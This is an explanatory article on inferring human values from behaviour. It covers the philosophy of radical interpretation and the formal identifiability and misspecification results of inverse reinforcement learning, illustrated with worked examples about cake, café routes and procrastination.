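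Physicists sometimes need more than predictions, as in the launch codes example. But a physicist who inverts a theory twice can still answer what-if questions correctly if she translates the questions too, and her observations tell her how. An observer who has only the woman's behaviour can't check her likes and dislikes in this way, because nobody observes rewards directly.

Kokotajlo's answer has some force if the reversal makes the description longer. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the prior would favour the original pair by about a thousand to one. But a reversed pair need not contain any minus signs. Engineers often describe a controller as minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward, and the two descriptions are about equally long, so the length of a program does not show whether a number in it is a reward or a cost. If the shortest program for the woman's behaviour chose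 actions to minimise a number, a machine that took this number for her reward would pursue everything she avoids.

### Adding a few obvious constraints

According to Armstrong, giving the machine a few obvious assumptions, such as that people like some things more than others and make mistakes, would not solve the problem. He agreed that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the degenerate pairs, but pairs almost as degenerate would then take their place, and excluding those would require more information. By the time engineers had excluded every unreasonable pair, he argued, they would essentially have written the sensible one by hand.

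In an online talk, Armstrong gave the example of an agent whose design we know completely. Observations feed into its knowledge, its knowledge can change its preferences, and the two together determine its actions. If someone erased the labels from a diagram of this design, an observer could swap "knowledge" and "preferences" and the diagram would still fit. Knowing the design excludes a huge number of interpretations, but Armstrong thought it still left far too many.

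Another apparently obvious constraint is to believe what people say about themselves. A reader of Kokotajlo's critique pointed out that people watching television often admit they would be exercising if they were more rational, which seems to rule out the idea that they want whatever they do. Armstrong replied that speaking is also an action, and that an observer needs some assumption to tell whether the speaker means it. The indifferent planner, for example, outputs the woman's remarks about her diet as well as her suppers.

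Programmers often add such assumptions without noticing. If a clickbait filter removes an article it should have kept, the programmer calls this a bug and patches it. But the judgement that the article was not clickbait is the programmer's own. Armstrong thought this usually works because people's values are so similar.

Armstrong sounded more hopeful in the same talk than in his reply to Kokotajlo. Psychologists have published a vast number of judgements about which behaviours are biases. He hoped that a fairly small set of assumptions would let a machine use this research, and that perhaps the first 2% of the work would be the hardest. Engineers would then have to specify whose judgements to trust rather than list the biases themselves. Nobody has shown how many assumptions this would take.

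### How people read one another

People seem to use simplicity to judge each other's motives. Kokotajlo imagined someone who professes to care about the poor but gives little, gives it conspicuously and gives it to ineffective causes. One could explain away each of these facts, or conclude that he wants other people to think he cares. The second explanation is simpler, and many people would believe it for that reason. But both explanations assume that he has ordinary human goals and pursues them more or less sensibly. Simplicity may well help people choose between explanations once they have made that assumption.

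In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong traced the assumption to what he called the empathy machine, people's evolved capacity to model others as human. He suggested that people's goals, their ideas about their goals and their expectations of how others will behave all evolved together. That would explain why guessing what somebody wants also helps to predict what they will do. This capacity makes it easy for people to divide behaviour into wants and mistakes, but the division is very hard to program, like many things that people find easy.

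Armstrong compared this to explaining lightning by saying that Thor is angry. The explanation feels simpler than electromagnetism because people already know what anger is like, but an observer who had to start by describing an angry mind would find it much more complex. Building the empathy machine into a programming language might make the sensible pair short, but it would just move the normative assumptions into the language.

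### The principle of charity

Philosophers studied a similar problem long before anyone tried to teach values to machines. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could come to understand someone whose language she does not know. In an example he took from W. V. Quine, a speaker says "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. Whether the speaker holds that sentence true depends on both what it means and what he believes, so the interpreter has to infer two unknowns from one kind of evidence. The assistant has the same problem when it tries to infer both a planner and a reward function from suppers.

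Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons logically and that most of his beliefs about his surroundings are true. Davidson thought that a creature had to meet standards of rationality to have thoughts at all, so if an interpreter could not find enough consistency in its behaviour, there would be nothing to interpret. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, he did not mean the principle as a kindness to the speaker or as a hypothesis about the speaker's intelligence.

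Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, posed a broader problem, in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man, Karl, and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Davidson's method begins with the sentences Karl holds true. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first and to treat his speech as one more kind of behaviour, which brings Lewis's version closer to value learning. His principle of charity also covers desires, so the interpreter should suppose that Karl wants what she would want in his place, making allowances for his upbringing. A separate Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.

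In the cake example, the Rationalization Principle alone would allow the greedy pair, in which the woman wants exactly what she eats. Charity excludes the reading in which she hates all her food, because the interpreter does not hate food. The two principles may conflict on tired evenings. If the interpreter would want salad in her place, charity favours the reading in which she wants salad, while the Rationalization Principle favours the one in which she wants the cake. Lewis expected such conflicts, and thought that a compulsive thief's confused desires might have several equally good interpretations.

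But he would not accept that two different interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. He wrote that a proof that they could would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints". Armstrong and Mindermann concluded something similar from their theorem.

Lewis (1983) also anticipated the problem of reversed values, warning in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that a perverse interpretation can fit a person perfectly if its errors cancel out. He proposed favouring interpretations that refer to natural properties, such as being blue, over artificial ones. If some properties are more natural than others, this might provide a principled vocabulary for measuring simplicity. It is less clear that it would exclude reversed values, since they would still refer to the same properties.

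Lewis (1983) later argued, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, that an interpreter should look for the best scheme for interpreting people in general, rather than Karl alone, and that Karl has whatever desires this scheme assigns to him. Similarly, a faulty calculator has a number in its memory if it is in the state that stores that number in other calculators of the same model. This approach helps with unusual individuals, but a machine that relied on behaviour alone could still infer the reverse of the whole species' values.

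Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, object that charity depends on the interpreter, so three people with different desires would charitably interpret the same person in three different ways. Lewis had considered the complaint that charity relies on "only our opinion", and asked whether it would be better to rely on an opinion we don't hold. That answer is reasonable when one person is trying to understand another, but less satisfying when a company builds an assistant for millions of people, because someone has to decide whose opinion the assistant will use.

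### Whether there is a fact about what someone wants

Lewis and Armstrong agree that an interpreter needs constraints but disagree about their nature. For Lewis, they are common-sense platitudes that help define words like "desire", so an interpreter who ignored them would be talking about something else. Armstrong regards them as a human habit that a machine need not share. In his view, a preference is an interpretation of an agent, and no natural fact determines which interpretation is right.

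Armstrong based his preference stance on the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating something as a rational agent in order to predict what it will do. The preference stance is meant instead to find out what people want so that a machine can provide it, and the interpretation that predicts behaviour best may be useless for this. Armstrong imagined a superintelligent machine that has access to all the world's video feeds and social science, predicts people perfectly and concludes that they are fully rational, and he wrote that it "would not be wrong".

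A commenter called Veedrac thought this went too far. Veedrac would rather have a happy and meaningful life than one of pure agony, and held that anyone who denied this would be making a factual error. By analogy, a temperature scale can give higher numbers to hotter things or to colder things, and simplicity doesn't favour either choice, but fire is still hotter than ice. Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would attribute any specific preferences to people as a matter of objective fact. He thought it was enough that people can find preferences in themselves and in each other. Veedrac then asked whether Armstrong's claim about outside observers would still hold for one who fully understood conscious experience.

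The analogy with temperature works because people can feel heat and cold without first agreeing on a scale. An observer who could tell how the woman feels would have a similar advantage, and Theorem 1 does not rule this out. But she may enjoy the cake and still wish she had eaten the salad, and the observer would have to decide whether the enjoyment or the wish shows what she wants.

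## What behaviour reveals once a model of rationality is assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann proved their theorem for an observer that has to infer the planner and the reward function together. Most inverse reinforcement learning researchers avoid this problem by assuming a planner. They might assume that a person always takes the best action, or that she makes random mistakes but favours better options. With the planner fixed, behaviour rules out many reward functions, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely which ones remain. Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the machine will do with the reward function.

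### Optimal behaviour and the zero reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the simplest case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The person acts optimally, and her reward depends only on the state she is in. They characterised every reward function that would make her policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as

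(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the reward in each state and γ is the discount factor. P_π is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under her policy, and P_a is the same table when she always takes action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives her expected total discounted reward from each state under her policy. The condition therefore requires that she could never increase this expected reward by taking a different action once and then returning to her policy.

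If we assume that a person acts optimally, a reward of zero everywhere fits anything she does, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which her actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty that favours functions with few non-zero rewards. This gives a definite answer, but the rule is a heuristic and nothing in her behaviour supports it.

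Still, assuming optimality keeps the observer from mistaking her values for their opposites, which observation alone could not do. If R satisfies the condition, and her action in at least one state is strictly better under R than some alternative, then −R fails the condition.

### Potential shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to alter a reward function without altering anyone's best course of action. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it, *potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replaces R with

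R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that follows action a. A state that ends the episode must have a potential of zero.

Suppose the student can walk from home straight to the library or stop at a café on the way, and the episode ends at the library. For illustration, let her discount factor be 0.5 and the potentials be 2 for home, 6 for the café and 0 for the library.

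| Walk | Reward R | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to library | 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| Home to café | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 |
| Café to library | 4 | 0 − 6 = −6 | −2 |

Under R, the direct route is worth 2 and the route through the café is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Under R′, they are worth 0 and 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1. Both totals have fallen by 2, the potential of home, so she still prefers the café route by 1. The total for any route falls by the potential of its starting point because, after discounting, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added.

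Yet the walk from the café to the library is the best part of her evening under R and the worst under R′. While her discount factor stays at 0.5, we couldn't tell from any record of her walks which function is right. If it fell to 0.1 and her rewards stayed the same, the direct route would be better under R (2 against 1.4), but the café route would still be better under R′ (1.8 against 0).

### Ambiguity that more environments can remove

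Amin and Singh distinguished ambiguity that does not matter, which they called representational, from ambiguity that an experimenter can remove. For example, the difference between (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) is representational because they are the same rewards in different units. Experiments also cannot rule out the zero reward function, because an agent with that reward function may do anything. Amin and Singh therefore did not require an algorithm to recognise such an agent.

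Experimental ambiguity arises when the observer has seen too few situations. In one maze, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like y and pass through it when this adds no steps. Moving the walls reveals that y does attract the agent. Another maze shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

An experimenter who could build any environment from a fixed set of states could place each state on a scale from worst to best for the agent. The first experiments pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choices show which is better, and repeated knockout rounds find the best and worst states overall. In each remaining state, the experimenter then lets the agent choose between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability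 α and to the best state otherwise. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values for α locates the point at which the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's position on the scale. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

Amin and Singh acknowledged that nobody has this much control over an agent's surroundings. They also simulated an experimenter who could only move the walls of a 10 × 10 maze. The best single-maze method was off by more than 5 on a scale that ran to 10, and choosing a series of informative mazes worked better. All of this assumes the agent acts optimally in every new maze and wants the same things in each.

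### What noisy choices add

An optimal agent's choices reveal which of two options is better, but if an agent sometimes takes the worse one, how often it does so also reveals how much better the other is. Under *Boltzmann rationality*, the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. Suppose the woman from the cake example eats cake on 73% of her tired evenings and salad on the rest. The odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so cake is worth about one unit more to her than salad. At 88% it would be worth about two units more. If she wanted nothing, she would choose each food equally often, so the zero reward function no longer fits. The observer must still assume how noisy her choices are, because a strong preference with a lot of noise produces the same percentages as a weak preference with little noise.

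Much of the theory concerns *maximum-entropy* behaviour, in which the agent gets a bonus for varying its choices. A Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as if it would act optimally afterwards, while a maximum-entropy agent accounts for the randomness of its later choices.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what a maximum-entropy agent's policy leaves open. An environment with n states and k actions has nk rewards to find. The agent's choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free, one for each state. Let v(s) be the total value the agent expects from state s. For any choice of v whatsoever, exactly one reward function produces both v and the observed policy π:

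f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here λ is the weight of the bonus for variety, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads to s′, and the sum runs over possible next states. The terms in v are potential shaping again. They are undetermined because we can't tell from the policy whether the agent favours an action for its own sake or for what comes afterwards.

Observing a second agent with the same rewards can resolve this if that agent discounts the future differently, or if its actions have sufficiently different effects. Cao and colleagues proved that the two policies together then fix the rewards up to a constant, as the café example with two discount factors suggests. The two situations must differ a good deal, or small errors in estimating the policies lead to large errors in the rewards. The approach also makes the strong assumption that two people, or one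 person at two times, want exactly the same things and differ only in patience or circumstances.

How much new environments help also depends on how one defines a reward. Cao and colleagues define it as a function of a state and an action, regardless of where the action leads. If the reward can also depend on the next state, as in the shaping formula above, potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment with the same discount factor, so no number of such environments would remove the ambiguity it creates.

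Behaviour in a single environment is sometimes enough to identify an agent's rewards. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied maximum-entropy agents that act for a fixed number of steps in deterministic environments. If the agent can reach every state from every other state, a long enough period of behaviour determines its rewards up to a constant, provided that the environment is *aperiodic*. This means that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop through the environment.

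Suppose a mouse on a chessboard has to move to a neighbouring square at every step, so it alternates between black and white squares. Adding a bonus to every white square raises the total reward for every path from a given start by the same amount, so it doesn't change what the mouse does. If the mouse can also stand still, it can linger on white squares, and its behaviour will reveal the bonus. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer mice's preferences to build a maze in which the mice can stay put.

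Randomness can completely hide an agent's preferences. In a counterexample from the same paper, every action leads to a random state. The agent may strongly prefer one of those states, but it can't seek that state out, so it behaves as if it were indifferent. Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to environments with some randomness, as long as the agent's actions differ enough in where they lead.

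### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

A machine may not need someone's exact reward function, an idea that Skalse and colleagues made precise. Any source of data divides the possible reward functions into groups whose members would all produce the same data. With unlimited data, an observer can identify the right group but not the right function within it. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the functions in a group give the same result. For example, R and R′ would produce the same walks by the student, and a machine that only had to plan her walk would choose the same route with either.

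The table below applies this to several kinds of data. A trajectory is a complete course of events, and a fragment is part of one. In a noisy comparison, the chance that a rater prefers one option depends on the difference between the two options' total rewards, by the same formula as in Boltzmann rationality. Redistribution means moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

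| Data | What remains undetermined | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? | Enough in a new environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that leaves the same actions best | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes | No |
| Maximum-entropy behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes | No |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards for unreachable steps | Yes | Only if the discount factor is the same and every step was reachable before |
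| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes | Only if every step was possible before |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero | Not always | Not always |

The first row assumes that when several actions are equally good, the person sometimes takes each of them. This excludes the zero reward function, under which every action is equally good and she would sometimes take them all.

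Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. If a rater prefers a single step to an empty fragment with probability P, the reward for that step is log(P/(1 − P)) divided by β, which measures the rater's reliability. A rater who never made mistakes would reveal only whether the reward was positive. This advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, which is also the form of the Bradley-Terry model used to train reward models.

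The last column of the table is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a reward function in a new setting. Suppose the student has an even chance of getting a quiet desk or a noisy one when she goes to the library. If a quiet desk is worth 1 to her and a noisy one 0, a visit is worth 0.5 on average. It is also worth 0.5 if the quiet desk is worth 0 and the noisy one 1, or if they are worth −9 and 10. We cannot tell which of the three versions is right from how often she goes to this library. In another library, where 90% of the desks are quiet, a visit would be worth an average of 0.9, 0.1 or −7.1 to her, depending on the version.

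Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds very generally. If an action's possible outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment than in the old one, then for any value, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The problem disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, but the observer must then assume that what the student gets from a visit does not depend on the desk.

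This weakens one of the main reasons for inferring rewards instead of copying behaviour, that rewards should carry over better to new surroundings. Observing her in several libraries would help. Combining different kinds of data can also help, and Skalse and colleagues proved that it always does when each kind can distinguish some rewards that the other can't. However, most kinds of data from a single environment seem to leave similar ambiguities about the reward.

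These results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the person chooses. The observer must also know what the person believes about her surroundings. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that any model of how a person chooses will ever be completely free of error.

### Three gaps in the standard model of comparisons

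Comparisons have become especially important because engineers use them to train reward models. They usually assume that a rater tends to prefer whichever segment of behaviour has the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that in some cases comparisons that follow this assumption do not reveal even the best policy.

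Even a rater who never makes mistakes may not reveal enough to determine what an agent should do. Suppose the agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. But a rater comparing outcomes will prefer the prize to the safe outcome, and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11.

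Another gap appears when episodes can vary in length. Adding the same constant to the reward for every step does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length, because both totals change by the same amount, but it can drastically change behaviour. An agent that loses 1 point per step will hurry to its goal, but if engineers infer a reward of +1 per step from the same comparisons, the best policy is to avoid the goal for as long as possible. Knox and colleagues found that, without a workaround, the standard model performed catastrophically in simple grid worlds for this reason.

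Finally, when each segment is only one step long, comparisons contain no information about the discount factor, and different discount factors can make different policies best. The best-known applications to language models use one-step segments. The missing information does no harm if training treats each reply as a complete episode, because there are no later rewards to discount. It could matter if engineers used the same reward model to train a system to plan over many steps.

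Noisy comparisons look much better in the table above because Skalse and colleagues let raters compare fragments of different lengths, including empty ones, and took the discount factor as given.

Knox and colleagues proposed that raters judge segments by *regret*, meaning how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best the agent could have done. In their example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and another scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The first car has the higher total reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second, which has lower regret.

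If raters judge by regret, unlimited comparisons always reveal the best policies, with or without noise and even if the discount factor is unknown. Segments made up entirely of best actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are best in each state. Knox and colleagues call this identifiability, but it is a weaker standard than determining the reward function itself, because the inferred reward function needs to have the right best policies only in the environment the comparisons came from.

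The proof shows that raters would be more informative if they judged by regret, but not that they do judge this way. Knox and colleagues collected preferences about a delivery-route game from people recruited online, and the regret model predicted those preferences better than the standard model did. But the regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best course of action, which is less likely in fields they know little about.

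### People who discount inconsistently

All the planners so far discount each step of delay by the same factor. People who plan to wait for $110 and then take the $100 don't discount this way. Psychologists often describe them with *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines what an observer can learn about such people.

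They gave the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym, with k = 1. Joining has a utility of −1, exercising has a utility of −16, and the benefits that follow have a utility of 30. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would now rather go home.

What she does depends on how she handles this reversal. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive one joins and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees that she would skip the exercise, so she never joins. These are three planners with the same rewards and discounting, and an observer has to assume one of them before inferring anything.

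Skalse and Abate added Boltzmann noise to each of the three planners. For the naive and sophisticated planners, they proved that behaviour determines the rewards up to a version of potential shaping that has no simple formula and depends on the environment. For all three, they also proved that an observer cannot generally work out what the person would do if she discounted differently. In nearly every environment where episodes always end, another reward function produces exactly the same behaviour under her actual discounting but has different best policies under consistent discounting. The only exception is when both kinds of discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away, and even then the problem occurs in some environments.

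The café example had the same problem, since R and R′ agreed at one discount factor and disagreed at another. It is more serious here because correcting someone's impatience requires working out what she would do without it. A machine could know exactly how the gym-goer discounts and watch her in one environment forever, yet still not learn the rewards it needs to advise a more consistent version of her. Even if it knew the exact rewards, it would need a normative assumption to decide whether to urge her to exercise.

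## What happens when the assumed model of the human is wrong

Nobody knows exactly how another person chooses, so inverse reinforcement learning nearly always involves some *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed model of human choice and how people really choose. A slightly wrong model sometimes leads to only slightly wrong conclusions about values, but a wrong model can also cause a machine to assign increasing confidence to a false conclusion.

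### A procrastinator who seems not to care

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans (2017) simulated a writer who has nine days to finish a tedious paper. The work takes 1 unit of effort, and finishing earns her a reward R, which shrinks very slightly each day she waits. She writes the paper on the ninth day. An observer who knows how much effort the work takes has to infer R.

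One program modelled her as choosing optimally apart from random noise. An optimal writer would do the work on the first day or never, since she gains nothing by waiting. The program therefore counted each idle day as evidence that the paper was not worth the effort, and after six days it gave a very high probability that R was below 1. When she finished, it attributed her behaviour to noise, and its estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started.

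Another program allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Suppose that she discounts like the gym-goer, with k = 1, and that on the tenth day she will receive a reward of 4 for finishing. She values working today at −1 but working tomorrow at only −1/2, so she puts it off, not foreseeing that she will do the same tomorrow. On the ninth day she can no longer put it off, and working is worth −1 + 4/2 = 1, so she works. A writer who values the paper at four times the effort would therefore still delay until the ninth day.

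Judging programs by how well they predict behaviour may not reveal that their model of the human is wrong. Steinhardt and Evans imagined someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program that models her as enjoying boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program that correctly represents her goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors in how it models her plans would drop it below 99%, and it would then score lower than the program that is wrong about what she values.

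Misjudging what people know or remember causes similar errors. Someone who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it might appear to enjoy resetting passwords.

Modelling the right weakness can help infer what a person prefers. In one example from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, a person eats at a doughnut shop on two outings and at a vegetarian café on a third. A model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts. A model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because someone heading for the café may give in when she passes the shop. That is not much better than a coin toss, and the figure rises if the model starts by assuming that random errors are less likely.

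In an experiment with 120 people, the same researchers showed one group two outings that suggested the walker preferred the café, then a third that ended at the doughnut shop. This group gave its highest rating to the explanation that the walker had given in to temptation. The result shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that either are correct.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

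*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors in the assumed model are harmless when data are unlimited. Suppose a person with true reward function R* chooses by a process g, so her policy is g(R*). The observer assumes a different process f and finds a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). The assumed model is *robust* to this error if R′ is always equivalent to R*. Equivalence can mean that the two functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

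| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best actions most often | A wrong noise level only |
| Maximum-entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on variety only |

An observer who assumes a person is Boltzmann-rational will still find her best policy even if her choices don't follow the exponential formula, as long as she takes no other action more often than the best one. This holds whether she takes the best action 60% or 95% of the time.

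This condition fails when a person's most common choice is a mistake. It fails for the writer on eight days out of nine, and for the woman who eats cake when tired, if eating it is a mistake. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Rohin Shah explained that treating a repeated mistake as noise under the Boltzmann-rational model would mean assuming that the person tosses a coin every time and always gets tails. The more likely inference under the model is that the person wanted to do what they did.

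The tolerance also depends on the observer knowing the person's discount factor and how her surroundings respond to her actions. Skalse and Abate proved that if the observer is even slightly wrong about either, none of the standard models can guarantee the correct optimal policies. They presumed at the time, however, that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct answer.

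### How a tiny error becomes a large one

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that no such guarantee exists. To measure the distance between two reward functions, it first removes potential shaping and redistribution, which don't affect the ranking of policies. It then rescales both functions to the same size and compares them. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

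If the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the standard models provably cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next. In the worst case, the observer does no better than someone who picks a reward function at random.

The student's walk to the library shows how this can happen. Suppose her true rewards are the ones given earlier and her discount factor is 0.90, but the observer believes it is 0.91. Suppose also that her choices are noisy in a known way, so the observer can infer exactly how much she prefers the café route to the direct one.

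| Reward function | Home to library | Home to café | Café to library | Advantage of café route at 0.91 | Advantage of café route at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.64 | 2.60 |
| Inferred | 2 | −359.4 | 400 | 2.60 | −1.40 |

Her choices reveal an advantage of 2.60. The inferred function gives exactly that advantage at the assumed discount factor of 0.91, so it fits everything she does. At her real discount factor, however, it favours the direct route.

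If a machine used the inferred reward function and planned with a discount factor of 0.91, its two mistakes would cancel and it would send her to the café. The harm comes when somebody corrects the discount factor or uses the reward function in a new setting. For example, a machine that found her already at the café would calculate that walking on to the library was worth 400 to her.

Those numbers are implausible. If the observer knew that every reward was between −10 and 10, it would misjudge the café route's advantage by at most 0.1, too little to change the answer here. An error of that size could still change the answer for someone almost indifferent between the routes. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single counterexample is enough to make a model fail. They suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the negative results,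 but the observer would then have to be sure that the remaining functions included the true one.

Mistakes about a person's surroundings can also mislead an observer. Her behaviour shows only what an action is worth to her on average across its possible outcomes. An observer who is even slightly wrong about the chances of those outcomes may therefore badly misjudge what she wants.

Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the observed policy, which are inevitable when an observer estimates it from a limited number of choices. A Boltzmann-rational woman who prefers cake to salad by 0.001 eats cake about 50.03% of the time, and one with the opposite preference eats it about 49.97% of the time, so a tiny error is enough to confuse the two. Skalse and Abate granted that this example is not very worrying, since such faint preferences may be rare. But they proved that the problem remains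 even if every reward function must have a minimum size, because most of that size may come from potential shaping, which does not affect behaviour.

### Misjudging which options the person had

An observer who correctly models how a person chooses can still infer the wrong values if it is mistaken about which options she considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

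Simulations of this problem used four grid worlds containing lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route she had considered, and a robot inferred her rewards using its own list of the routes she might have taken. Regret was the reward lost compared with a robot that had the right list, so a negative figure means the wrong list happened to help. Each row below summarises 24 trials.

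| Did the person consider the best route? | Robot's list compared with hers | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Each has routes the other lacks | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Each has routes the other lacks | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong list usually did no harm. The high mean in the last row came from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In that row, the person's choice can be the worst route on the robot's list. In one example, she had considered only two routes, both with a lot of lava, and chose the slightly better one. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that she preferred longer routes with more lava.

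Freedman and colleagues also proved that the average regret is exactly zero when the person makes the same choice from either list and each list is as likely to be hers as the robot's. Swapping the lists then turns any loss into an equal gain. This explains the symmetry between the first two rows, but the worst cases don't meet these conditions.

They suggest giving the robot a generous list, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. But a generous list can also cause errors, as in the peanut example, where the robot's list was too long. They chose most of the lists at random, which they admit is unrealistic. When they gave the simulated person a more natural bias, considering only routes that ended at the goal, the regret was 0.67.

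### When a better model gives better answers

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked when a more accurate model of the human also makes the inferred rewards more accurate. They measured the error in the inferred reward function by the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones. They measured the error in the human model by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the person's true behaviour, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between each action's true probability and the probability the model gave it.

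One negative result applies when a person's actions vary continuously, like the pressure of a foot on a pedal. For any assumed model and any finite record of actions, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true parameters are very far from the inferred ones. However, the proof constructs a very odd person, whose bias affects exactly the recorded actions and not others that are almost identical.

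They then proved that the problem disappears if the policies of both the real person and the model are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. This roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never causes her to switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the error in the values.

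Hong and colleagues derived a similar limit for a wrong discount factor. It doesn't contradict the example of the student, though it seems to, because they assumed that the data determine a single reward function, which rules out the absurd alternative with a reward of 400. Their limit can also be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it allows a divergence of about 11. A model with that much error would typically give the person's actions probabilities tens of thousands of times too low.

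Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether log-concavity is typical, and Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation task that violates it. Skalse and Abate also criticise the squared distance, because doubling every reward can change the parameters a great deal without changing which behaviour is best, and two very small reward functions can be close together even when the best behaviour under one is the opposite of the best behaviour under the other.

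The experiments were more encouraging than the theory. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control over events, misjudged the power of an engine or were still learning the task. In each case, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, and used mixtures of this program and a near-perfect player as their model of the human. The more closely the mixture resembled the human players, the more accurately the researchers could infer where the players were trying to land.

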